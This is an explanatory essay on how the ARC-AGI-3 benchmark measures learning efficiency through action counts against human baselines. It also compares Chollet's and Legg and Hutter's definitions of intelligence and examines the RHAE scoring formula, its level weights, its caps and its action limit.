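# Measuring how efficiently AI systems learn new tasks, and how to build the human baseline

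## Pass rates, action counts and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI systems to compare them. Most benchmarks produce a pass rate, the share of tasks a system completes, regardless of how much effort it took. A newer kind of benchmark also counts the actions a system needs to work out and finish a task it has not seen before, and divides the number of actions a human took by that count.

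Suppose two players both finish an unfamiliar game, the first in 40 actions and the second in 4,000. Both have a pass rate of 100%, but the second player took a hundred times as many actions. Most likely, the first player understood the game after a few experiments, while the second kept trying moves until something happened to work.

Real programs differ in much the same way. In the summer of 2025 ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds tests of general intelligence for machines, ran a small competition on early versions of its games. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that an entry named Explore It Till You Solve It, a partly random search that kept a map of the screens it had reached, completed 12 levels using 278,158 actions. Fluxonian, an entry built around a language model, completed 5 levels using 11,890 actions. The search program completed far more levels, but Fluxonian got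 8.04% to its 3.64% on ARC Prize's score, which rewards using fewer actions relative to human players. The human figures behind those scores were preliminary, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the order of the two entries did reverse.

### The basic terms

An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action based on what it observes, then observes the result. ARC Prize uses the word "environment" for what the agent interacts with. In ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of 135 turn-based puzzle games, each environment is a game with a series of levels.

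An action is one move or input that the environment registers. Reasoning between moves and calls to tools such as a code interpreter do not count. Nothing in these games changes until the player acts, so an agent can deliberate for an hour over a single click and use only one action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an action as an input that "affects the environment state", which leaves some doubt about whether a click on an unresponsive part of the screen counts. Such clicks seem to count in practice, since ARC Prize reports that StochasticGoose, the agent that won the 2025 competition, opened one game with nearly 350 moves of fruitless clicking.

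A first run is a player's first and only attempt at a game they have never seen. The restriction matters because players use actions for both exploration (finding out what the controls do and what counts as winning) and execution (carrying out a plan). On a second attempt, players skip most of the exploration. Persistent players of the 2025 preview games practised until they had found the shortest possible route through a game, and the action count from such a run reflects memory much more than learning.

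The human baseline is the human result that serves as the yardstick for an AI result. In ARC-AGI-3 it is a number of actions for each level, roughly the middle count among the people who finished that level on a first run. Dividing the baseline by the AI system's count on the same level gives its action efficiency:

action efficiency = human baseline ÷ AI system's actions

If the baseline for the imaginary game above is 40 actions, the quick player has an action efficiency of 40/40, or 1, and the slow player has one of 40/4,000, or 0.01. A value above 1 means the system needed fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize squares this ratio for each level when calculating its headline score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE).

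### One game as a player meets it

The game ls20 is one of the 25 that ARC Prize has made public. Its code name is deliberately meaningless because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

The player faces a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees the grid as coloured squares on a screen, while a program receives it as whole numbers from 0 to 15, sometimes as a short run of grids when something is moving. There are up to seven kinds of input. The first five are simple keys whose effects vary from game to game, though the first corresponds loosely to "up", according to *Actions*, a page of ARC Prize's developer documentation. On a keyboard, the first four are the arrow keys and the fifth is a general-purpose key. The other two inputs are a click on any cell and an undo. Most games permit only some of the seven, and the interface lists which. A separate reset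 command restarts play and is the only input the game accepts after a game over.

ARC Prize gives players almost no instructions. Its prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explains only how to submit a move. Human participants got the same prompt and the same list of available inputs, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Nobody tells the humans or the AI systems what the shapes are, what the keys do to them or what winning would look like.

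In ls20 the player moves a single object around a map. The player has to discover that the task is to bring a symbol to a matching object, putting the symbol through various transformations on the way. Someone who understands this can plan a route, but someone who doesn't can still get through the first level by accident. ARC Prize calculated that random play wins it once in 355 tries. The designers accept this on an opening level, which works as a tutorial, but for levels in general they aimed for no more than one random success in 10,000.

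Players take the levels in a fixed order, and finishing one unlocks the next. Every game has at least six levels, and the public games have between six and ten. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who passed a level by chance tends to get stuck later. Of the 13 people who tried the game ls20 in ARC Prize's study, six finished all seven levels. The best of the others finished five.

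In another game, ft09, the player completes patterns that sometimes overlap, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until they reach given heights. Levels also differ greatly in length. The first level of vc33 takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50, which is one reason ARC Prize compares players level by level. If actions were added up over the whole game, a few wasted on the sixth level would hide any difference between players on the first.

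### From puzzles on a page to games

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series that began in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles based on that idea. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts at each. Answers are marked right or wrong, and the score is a pass rate. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, against about 30 for one of the originals. The winning competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in 2025, and *ARC Prize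 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% for the winner in the December 2026 results. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, after a preview in summer 2025, and plans a fourth version, on the invention of new ideas, for early 2027.

The change from static puzzles to interactive games made it possible to count actions. A static puzzle gives the test taker all the evidence at the start and records only the answers, so with two attempts the number of "actions" could only be one or two. The learning happens out of sight, in a brain or in a model's computation, and the two have no common unit. ARC Prize did plot scores on the older tests against the money each system cost to run, but this measures computation, not how much experience the system needed. In a game with no instructions, the player has to gather evidence one move at a time, and every move leaves the same kind of record whether a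 person or a program made it.

To measure learning efficiency, an interactive test must also count the player's actions, on games the player could not have practised. AI researchers had used Atari video games as tests for years, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a project page from the preview period, faults that work for ignoring efficiency and for having no truly hidden test set. As the technology site The Decoder pointed out at the launch, ARC-AGI-3's action-based scores are not comparable with scores on the first two versions, because 50% no longer means half the tasks.

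When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, frontier models all scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a frontier model had passed the human reference under one of two test conditions. Its best score was 99.9% under that condition and 62.7% under the other.

### The choices behind the number

Someone has to make at least six choices before a ratio of two counts means anything, and reasonable people could make each one differently.

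- What to count. ARC Prize counts actions and lets reasoning, time and money go free. Its own paper calls this an "opinionated decision", which seems fair, since a system could save actions by spending enormous amounts of computation on each one.
- How to turn the counts into a score. Levels differ in length and difficulty, and some players never finish them. The formula has to deal with all of this, and two sensible formulas can put the same systems in a different order.
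- Which human number to divide by. The best player, the typical player and the shortest possible route give three different denominators. ARC Prize changed its own mind here: it started with the second-best person on each level and moved to the median in April 2026, partly because a lucky early choice could decide the second-best count.
- Whom to test. ARC Prize paid members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco. Puzzle enthusiasts would presumably have set a stricter baseline, and people in a hurry to leave a looser one.
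- Under what conditions. A model plays through a harness, the software that feeds it observations and keeps its memory, and the harness can matter as much as the model. Faisal gives 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves, and 70.3% under ARC Prize's minimal setup. An earlier OpenAI model gained even more in proportion, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) announces. It is not obvious which setup is the fair counterpart of a person sitting at a screen.
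- On which tasks. A low count is evidence of learning only if the player did not already know the game or a close relative of it. ARC Prize therefore keeps 110 of its 135 games out of public view and leaves results on the other 25 off its official leaderboard. On those 25 Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had reached about 99% by July, at a time when the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%.

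## Intelligence defined as efficiency of learning

Scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games have been much higher than scores on the hidden ones. The public games are easier, but developers can also study them, and Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a score means little unless one knows how much preparation went into it. Developers can give a system skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task, as programmers did when they wrote rules of thumb into chess computers, or by supplying training data. With enough recorded examples, a lookup table that returns the answer stored for the most similar past situation can do very well, although it has almost no ability to deal with anything new.

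In people, skill is decent evidence of intelligence. A strong chess player was born knowing nothing about chess and had limited time to practise, so they must have learned efficiently. A machine may owe the same skill to its programmers, or to more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

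Some definitions of intelligence don't require the ability to learn. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a language model that reliably answers questions in some domain. If its parameters are frozen and its computation is made deterministic, the model can no longer learn, but under the paper's definition it is still intelligent within that domain. The speed of acquiring skill is then a separate dimension. Much of this dispute seems to be about how to use the word "intelligence". Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, and a benchmark of learning requires only this weaker claim.

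In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) raises the more practical problem that a figure for learning efficiency assumes a constant learning rate. A player who takes a long time to find a game's first rule and then grasps the rest at once could get the same figure as a steady learner.

### Chollet's formula

With most of the subscripts left out, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of { ω × θ × Σ [ p × GD ÷ (P + E) ] }

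The fraction compares how far the system had to generalize (GD) with the information it had about the task from both prior knowledge (P) and experience (E). The skill threshold, θ, is the level of skill that counts as sufficient.

The evaluator chooses a set of tasks to average over, which Chollet calls the scope, and gives each task a weight, ω, for how much it matters. A system's intelligence is therefore defined only relative to a particular scope.

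A curriculum is everything that passes between the task and the system during training, including the situations, the system's responses and the feedback. Different curricula can lead to the same skill, so the sum includes every curriculum that brings the system up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability, p. A system that reaches the threshold only after a lucky series of examples has a lower total.

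Chollet defines the other three quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length is the string's algorithmic complexity, H. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long record of coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x, so it is small if y already contains most of x.

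Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard. Then:

- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial state)] ÷ H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts training on the task. Irrelevant knowledge does not count, so a memorized encyclopedia adds nothing to P unless it helps with this task.
- Experience: E = the sum over all steps of [H(Sol | current state) − H(Sol | current state, new data)], divided by H(Sol). Each step adds the amount by which the new data shortens what the system still has to find out. An observation that only confirms what the system already knows adds nothing.
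- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial state) ÷ H(Sol). TrainSol is the shortest program that performs optimally in the training situations, so GD is the share of the solution that neither TrainSol nor the initial state provides.

Suppose a player can pass every practice level of a game by pressing "right", but the test level has locked doors and keys. The shortest program that fits the practice levels is "press right", which contributes almost nothing to the full solution. For a system that knew nothing about doors, the generalization difficulty is close to 1. If the test level were just a longer corridor, it would be close to 0. (Chollet's prose describes GD as the share that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the unexplained share, and only that reading fits the name.)

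### Why nobody can calculate it

H is uncomputable. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to check every shorter candidate, but some of these run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but no procedure can determine how close the best one is to the minimum. Gurevich gives a short proof that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of H.

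H also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a constant to the length of a program. Gurevich points out that this constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, can greatly change a ratio. If the two lengths in GD are 1 bit and 100 bits, GD is 0.01. In a language where both are a million bits longer, GD becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1.

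Such a wasteful language is contrived, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect the constant to be small for reasonable choices of language. But solutions to simple puzzles can also be short, so even a small constant can change the ratio. If the two lengths are 10 and 100 bits, adding 50 bits to each raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.4.

Gurevich does not think this invalidates the definition, because he thinks Chollet's approach never really depended on the theory, which serves more as inspiration. Chollet considers measuring priors impractical and recommends comparing systems with similar priors.

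### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter had used the same theory to define intelligence quite differently. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

universal intelligence = Σ [ 2^(−K) × V ]

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity (Chollet's H), so simpler environments have more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

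Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure is no easier to calculate. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also depends on the choice of a reference computer, and this choice can make any agent optimal, according to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey that traces Chollet's definition back to Legg and Hutter's.

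Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for experience, which is the important difference for measuring learning. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. The first agent has the higher total reward until turn 640, when the second catches up and then moves ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters, and in their definition each environment determines this by how it spreads its rewards over time. Slow learning therefore lowers an agent's value only where it reduces the reward the agent earns. Chollet's formula counts all informative experience in the denominator, regardless of what the agent earned while gathering it.

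Legg and Hutter also object to building efficiency into the definition. They criticize W. D. Smith's proposal to allow only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, arguing that an agent able to solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. This is a fair point about computation, but it does not obviously apply to experience, because an agent that needs a million examples to learn a task has not solved a harder problem than one that needs ten.

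Legg and Hutter's formula also has no term for built-in knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low value because it can only play chess. If someone bundled it with a thousand other specialized programs, the value would go up, although nothing in the bundle had learned anything. Legg and Hutter could reply that the range of environments is infinite and the agent does not know which one it is in, so only a learner can do well across all of them. This reply works for the definition, but any real test has to use a finite sample of environments, as they acknowledge, and a developer can again supply the skills for that sample in advance. This seems to be the best argument for a denominator like Chollet's.

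The two definitions also differ in scope. Chollet rejects averaging over all possible environments, because human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would beat some machine learning algorithms on their measure.

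Chen criticizes Chollet's focus on humans, and *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) cites a recent proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to measure skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference point. A human scope seems right for a test meant to compare machines with people.

### What an action count keeps

Chollet sketched a more practical measure in his 2019 paper. He found the right-or-wrong format of his puzzles too limiting and suggested an interactive version, in which the test taker could ask for new examples, propose answers and get feedback until the answers were reliably correct. The score would be the amount of feedback needed. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to this, except that the player's own moves produce the evidence.

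| In Chollet's formula | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Scope | The set of games |
| Skill threshold | Finishing the level |
| Curriculum | A fixed order of levels, plus whatever the player's moves bring about |
| Experience | Actions on a first run |
| Generalization difficulty | No measurement; left to the game designers |
| Priors | No measurement; the comparison assumes they are roughly equal |

Counting actions is a rough substitute for measuring experience. A player who walks 20 squares to an exit they already know about learns nothing, so E does not change, but the count goes up by 20. The formula separates training from the test that follows, while the action count combines exploration and execution. Dividing by the human baseline removes some of this distortion, since the human had to walk the same 20 squares.

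The count also includes useless experiments, such as pressing a key again when its effect is already clear, which the formula would ignore. Here the count may be the better measure, because *ARC-AGI-3* names exploration as one of the four abilities the games are supposed to test, and choosing informative experiments is a large part of exploring well.

The action count does not measure generalization difficulty. A system that matches the human baseline gets the same action efficiency whether a level repeats the previous one or requires a new idea. The designers therefore have to make sure that the games demand generalization. One of their checks on novelty compares the lengths of programs that solve different games, a method loosely related to H. Chollet listed the lack of a measure of generalization difficulty as a weakness of his original puzzles, and the games still lack one.

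The designers follow Chollet's advice to compare people and AI systems that have similar priors. The games are meant to require only core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space and purposeful behaviour that people are born with or acquire very early. ARC Prize gives written English as an example of what to avoid, because it would disadvantage both people who don't know English and AI systems without extensive training on text. The official leaderboard also excludes systems that developers have prepared specially for the benchmark, so that a model is in much the same position as a person visiting the testing centre for the first time.

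Equal priors are still an assumption. An adult has decades of experience with physical objects and has probably played some video games. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read, probably including descriptions of thousands of games. It is hard to see how anyone could show that these give the person and the model the same head start.

### Folding four resources into one number

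Experience is only one of the resources a learner uses. Chollet mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as others that a definition could include, but left them out of his main formula. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk, and uses the number of actions as a single measure of all four.

ARC Prize gives three reasons for counting actions. The count penalizes brute force, since a system that blindly tries many options uses more moves than one that quickly works out the rules. It also reflects data use and risk, because fewer actions mean less data and less exposure to hazards in the game. Finally, it allows direct comparison between humans and AI.

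The argument is good for data, because every observation takes a move. It is weaker for risk, because a move that ends the game counts no more than a harmless one. None of the three reasons really applies to time and computation, because deliberation between moves isn't counted. In practice, ARC Prize has left time and computation out of the measure.

### The same count with different preparation

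The formula and the action count can differ greatly. Suppose two systems both finish a game in 50 actions, the same as the human baseline. The earlier levels serve as training and the last one as the test, and the shortest program that solves the last level is 1,000 bits long.

The newcomer has never trained on anything like this game. Its initial state contains 200 bits of the solution, and it gets the other 800 by playing. The veteran has trained on a hundred thousand similar games, so it starts with 900 bits and gets the other 100 by playing. Suppose also that 500 bits of the solution are in neither the newcomer's initial state nor the shortest program that fits the training levels, and that the corresponding figure for the veteran is 50 bits.

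| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50 | 50 |
| Action efficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| GD ÷ (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The two systems score the same by action count, but the newcomer scores ten times as high by Chollet's formula. The denominators are the same because the newcomer had to learn by playing whatever it lacked at the start. The difference is in the numerator, since the game was hardly a new problem for the veteran.

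Counting actions more carefully on this one game would not separate the two. A game with rules unlike anything in the veteran's training might separate them, because the veteran would then have to explore too and would presumably need more actions. An action count can therefore stand in for Chollet's formula only if the games are new to every system that plays them.

Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that RHAE, the score ARC Prize builds from action efficiency, measures how efficiently a system acted but does not show what it learned or which of its hypotheses it revised. They suggest changing the task or the evidence in a controlled way and checking whether the system's behaviour changes to match. In the example, one could change a single rule of the game and see whether the veteran noticed.

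### Whether the games test more than aptitude for one kind of puzzle

Even if preparation were equal, skill at learning these games might differ from skill at learning in general. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares several families of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and considers this the sharpest criticism of Chollet's definition, which is so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for that class.

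The ARC-AGI-3 games have a lot in common. They all use a grid of coloured cells and a handful of inputs, they change only when the player moves, and none of them involves language. Someone could learn such games quickly but still be slow to learn a trade or a foreign language.

Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. Aguilera Briones finds this reasonable but adds that making the test so strict is still a choice, and that it affects the verdict.

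ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and it expects to need new versions of the test as that gap moves. This goal supports the defenders, because a test of the gap does not have to represent the whole of intelligence. If ordinary people can learn a task quickly and no AI system can, AI systems lack something people have, however narrow the task is.

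But the reply only works when AI systems do badly on the games. It was a good answer at the launch, when frontier models scored close to zero. A system that matches people on the games has closed this gap, but its score is little evidence of whether other gaps remain. The objection has therefore become more important now that a frontier model has passed the human reference under one of the two test conditions.

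ARC Prize also claims more for the benchmark than the reply can support. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. Turn-based grid games are a small sample of the skills a human can acquire, so while a low score is good evidence that a system isn't AGI by that definition, a high score is much weaker evidence that it is.

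## How action counts become a score

ARC Prize compares AI systems across all of ARC-AGI-3 by turning action counts from hundreds of levels into a single percentage, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). Some of the choices in this short calculation can change which of two systems ranks higher.

### The forerunner in robot navigation

*ARC-AGI-3* names a measure from robotics as the inspiration for the formula. By 2018, researchers working on robots that find their way around buildings were using so many incompatible tests that a working group met to agree on common ones. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, published its recommendations. The main one was a score called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL):

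SPL = average over test runs of [ S × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ) ]

Here S is 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 if it didn't, p is the length of the path it took, and ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary gets an SPL of 0.5. So does a robot that takes the shortest path in half its runs and fails in the rest. A robot that succeeds half the time, with paths twice as long as necessary, gets 0.25. The robot also has to signal that it has arrived, because the working group did not want to reward one that reached the goal by accident.

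SPL has lasted well. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still lists it as a key metric.

ARC Prize kept SPL's basic idea of giving nothing for failure and scaling success by efficiency. SPL compares the robot with a perfect route. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings, and suggested testing people on the same routes to judge more reliably what counts as good. ARC Prize puts the human result into the formula, so a system can beat the baseline by a wide margin. In SPL, a robot's path can be only slightly shorter than the shortest path to the goal, when it stops just short but close enough to count as a success, and the max(p, ℓ) in the formula keeps such a run from scoring above 1. ARC Prize had to decide how much extra credit, if any, to give for beating the human.

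Counting actions instead of path length avoids some of SPL's faults. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that a robot can pause or turn on the spot without lengthening its path, so SPL doesn't penalize this waste. In ARC-AGI-3, a pointless key press counts as much as a useful one.

Another fault is that wasted actions lower the score more on a short task than on a long one. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) observes that a robot has almost no room for detours on a short path but plenty on a long one, and concludes that SPL scores are not comparable between datasets with very different path lengths. The same applies to games. Two wasted actions reduce action efficiency to 71% on a level with a human baseline of 5, but only to 96% on a level with a baseline of 50. The human baseline includes some exploration, which lessens the effect, but a short level still leaves less room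 for unproductive experiments.

### From one level to the whole benchmark

The first version of ARC Prize's score, from August 2025, was closer to SPL. It used the plain ratio of human to AI actions and gave all the levels of a game the same weight. ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch, and made further changes on 14 April. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. If h is the human baseline on a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, then:

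level score = (h ÷ a)², but at most 1.15, and 0 for an unfinished level

game score = Σ (level number × level score) ÷ Σ (level number), but at most the weighted share of levels finished

RHAE = average of the game scores

ARC Prize first computes the ratio separately for each level, partly because levels differ in length. Separate scores also show where an agent gets into trouble, which a total for the game would hide, and they remove any incentive to waste actions on one level when the game as a whole is still within budget. Only moves in the game count as actions, so if a model's reply is malformed and the software has to ask again, the retry isn't counted.

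ARC Prize then squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize thought that the plain ratio, which gives 50% for twice the human count, did too little to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. Squaring doesn't change the order of two agents on a single level. But it changes how much a wasted action lowers the score compared with an unfinished level, so it can change the ranking when ARC Prize adds levels together.

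The cap of 1.15 limits how much an exploit on one level can raise the score for the whole game. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI system finds a trick that takes 2, the ratio is 10 and its square is 100, which would outweigh every other level in the game without the cap. The cap was 1 until April, when ARC Prize raised it so that a single weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

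Next, each level gets a weight equal to its number. Early levels are easy, and an agent sometimes gets through one by luck, so ARC Prize wants them to count for less. In the paper's five-level example, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score and the last a third. Actual games are longer. In a six-level game, the first level counts for 5% and the last for 29%, and in a ten-level game these shares fall to 2% and 18%.

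The results of the 2025 preview competition show why weights were needed. ARC Prize lists Tomas Engine, an entry that crashed often and completed one level, using 79 actions. It scored 3.70%, slightly more than the 3.64% scored by Explore It Till You Solve It, a search program that completed 12 levels. Full marks on one level would earn 3.70% if the game had nine levels and the test had three games. With the present weights, full marks on the first level of such a game would earn about 0.7%.

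The weights can also change which model ranks first. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies RHAE to puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Its private test games have 20 levels each, and the first five together carry 7% of the weight. On those five levels, Anthropic's Fable-5 leads OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra-Pro by 36.4 to 29.8. Over all 20 levels, GPT-6-Astra-Pro leads by 12.8 to 8.3, having finished 10 of its 85 runs, compared with 2 for Fable-5. The paper's headline score uses the first five levels, which emphasizes learning new rules. The later levels mostly test planning with rules the player has already met.

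After the weighting, ARC Prize caps the game score at the weighted share of levels the system finished. Without this cap, an agent that finished three of five levels with the maximum score on each would get 46% for the game instead of 40%. As Ning and colleagues explain, doing better than the human on one level can therefore make up for doing worse on another, but not for leaving a level unfinished.

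Finally, ARC Prize takes the plain average over games, so a game with six levels counts as much as one with ten. Agents in the competition cannot raise their average by avoiding hard games, because the *ARC-AGI Toolkit* scores them on every available game, including those they never opened.

The average still has some noise. *ObjectNav Revisited* lists high variance as a fault of SPL, because a robot that just misses its goal gets no credit. RHAE applies the same all-or-nothing rule to every level, and failing a level also blocks the later ones. ARC Prize tests each model configuration in a single run. Ning and colleagues ran their 17 test games five times, and the seven best models' scores had standard deviations between 0.9 and 4.3 points. ARC Prize's semi-private set has 55 games, so the spread there is probably smaller, but a gap of a point or two between models could easily be due to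 chance.

### Whether the maximum is 1.15 or 1.32

ARC Prize has published two versions of the cap. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which gives a maximum level score of 1.3225. The paper's text puts the maximum at 115%.

The maximum score for a level is almost certainly 1.15, and the printed equation looks like a mistake. The release notes for the scoring software list an increase in the per-level *score* cap from 100% to 115%, and the scoring documentation gives 1.15 as the most a system can receive for a level. Ning and colleagues, who built their puzzles on the ARC-AGI-3 software, square the ratio before applying the cap. The notice in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* is ambiguous, because it describes the new cap as "1.15x human baseline", which could refer to the ratio or to the score.

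Recalculating scores from the paper's equation gives noticeably different results for strong systems. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still get 100% for the game while using up to 20% more actions than the human on the last level if the maximum is 1.15, or up to 68% more if the maximum is 1.3225.

The bonus is also easy to earn, because the square lets a system reach the cap of 1.15 by using about 7% fewer actions than the human. If it does this on levels 2 to 5, it can use any number of actions on level 1 and still get 100%, provided it finishes. A score of 100% therefore no longer guarantees that the system at least matched the human baseline on every level, as it did under the old cap of 1, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

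### Two agents on a five-level game

Suppose agent A finishes all five levels of a game and always needs twice as many actions as the human. Agent B matches the human exactly on levels 1 to 3, then gets stuck on level 4 and never finishes it. Their scores under different rules are:

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 100% | 60% |
| Plain ratio, equal weights | 50% | 60% |
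| Plain ratio, weighted by level number | 50% | 40% |
| Squared ratio, equal weights | 25% | 60% |
| Squared ratio, weighted by level number (RHAE) | 25% | 40% |

A is far ahead of B on pass rate. With ARC Prize's level weights, A also leads by 50 to 40 if the score uses the plain ratio, but B leads by 40 to 25 if the ratio is squared. The two agents tie at an exponent of about 1.32, and B leads at any higher exponent. ARC Prize explains why it wanted something steeper than the plain ratio, but its explanation would support an exponent of 1.5 or 3 just as much as 2.

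If all five levels counted equally, B would lead even without the square. The level weights favour agents that get far into a game, while the square favours agents that waste few actions, so the two rules favour different agents here.

B's lead is hard to defend as a measure of learning. A worked out all the game's rules, including how they combine in the last two levels, while B gave no evidence that it could learn those combinations. A is unlikely to have passed the late levels by trial and error, because random play hardly ever wins such levels and an agent that was merely trying things would normally need far more than twice the human action count. To overtake B under RHAE, A would have to reduce its count to less than 1.58 times the human's.

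Fluxonian's lead over a search program in the preview competition was a reversal of this kind, even before ARC Prize introduced the square. Fluxonian completed 5 levels and also outscored Blind Squirrel, which mapped the screens it had seen and completed 13 levels, including one whole game, for a score of 6.71%. Blind Squirrel used about nine times as many actions as Fluxonian, so in this case the score reflected a real difference in how the two played.

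A large gap between pass rate and RHAE can have several causes. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the company's agent completed 113 of the 182 public levels (62%) and scored 36.08% under the launch rules. Some of the difference must come from the levels it missed, which tend to be late ones with large weights, and some from extra actions on the levels it finished, but the total doesn't show how much comes from each. In a five-level game, an agent could score 6.7% by matching the human on level 1 and then getting stuck, or by finishing the whole game with nearly four times as many actions as the human. Anderson and colleagues recommended reporting other measures alongside SPL, including the full distribution of path-length ratios. Publishing the number of finished levels with every RHAE score, as ARC Prize did for the preview, would remove most of the ambiguity.

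### Stopping an agent at five times the human count

Testing a frontier model on the full set of games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize limits the number of actions. *ARC-AGI-3* states that on a level where the human median is n actions, "the agent is terminated after 5n actions". The paper calls the limit's effect on scores negligible because the formula gives so little credit for very inefficient play.

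This is correct for a single level, because an agent that needs more than five times the human action count would score less than 4% anyway. But players have to take the levels in order, so an agent that never finishes level 2 never reaches level 3.

Suppose an agent needs six times as many actions as the human on level 2 of a five-level game and matches the human on the other four levels. With no limit on actions, it would score 87.0%. If reaching the limit meant scoring zero on level 2 but continuing to level 3, it would score 86.7%, a negligible loss. If reaching the limit ends the game, it scores 6.7% because it has finished only level 1. If the agent instead used 7% fewer actions than the human on the other four levels, its bonuses would make up for level 2 and bring it to 100% with no limit, but it would still score 6.7% if the limit ended the game.

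Reaching the action limit very probably ends the game. The paper describes terminating the agent, and its formula assumes that the completed levels always run from level 1 to some level k without gaps. The toolkit has commands for making a move and restarting, but none for skipping a level. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, which run on the same software with a limit of 300 actions per level, an unsolved level ends the run. ARC Prize's testing policy does not mention the limit, so an unstated exception is possible, but it would have to override the basic rule that finishing a level unlocks the next.

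The limit's effect depends on the agent. One that needs six times the human count on every level would score only 2.8% with no limit, so stopping it barely lowers its score. The limit lowers the score much more for an agent that is slow once and then quick, like Chen's example of a learner who takes a long time to find the first rule of a game and then grasps the rest at once. Such a learner seems plausible in games that come without instructions.

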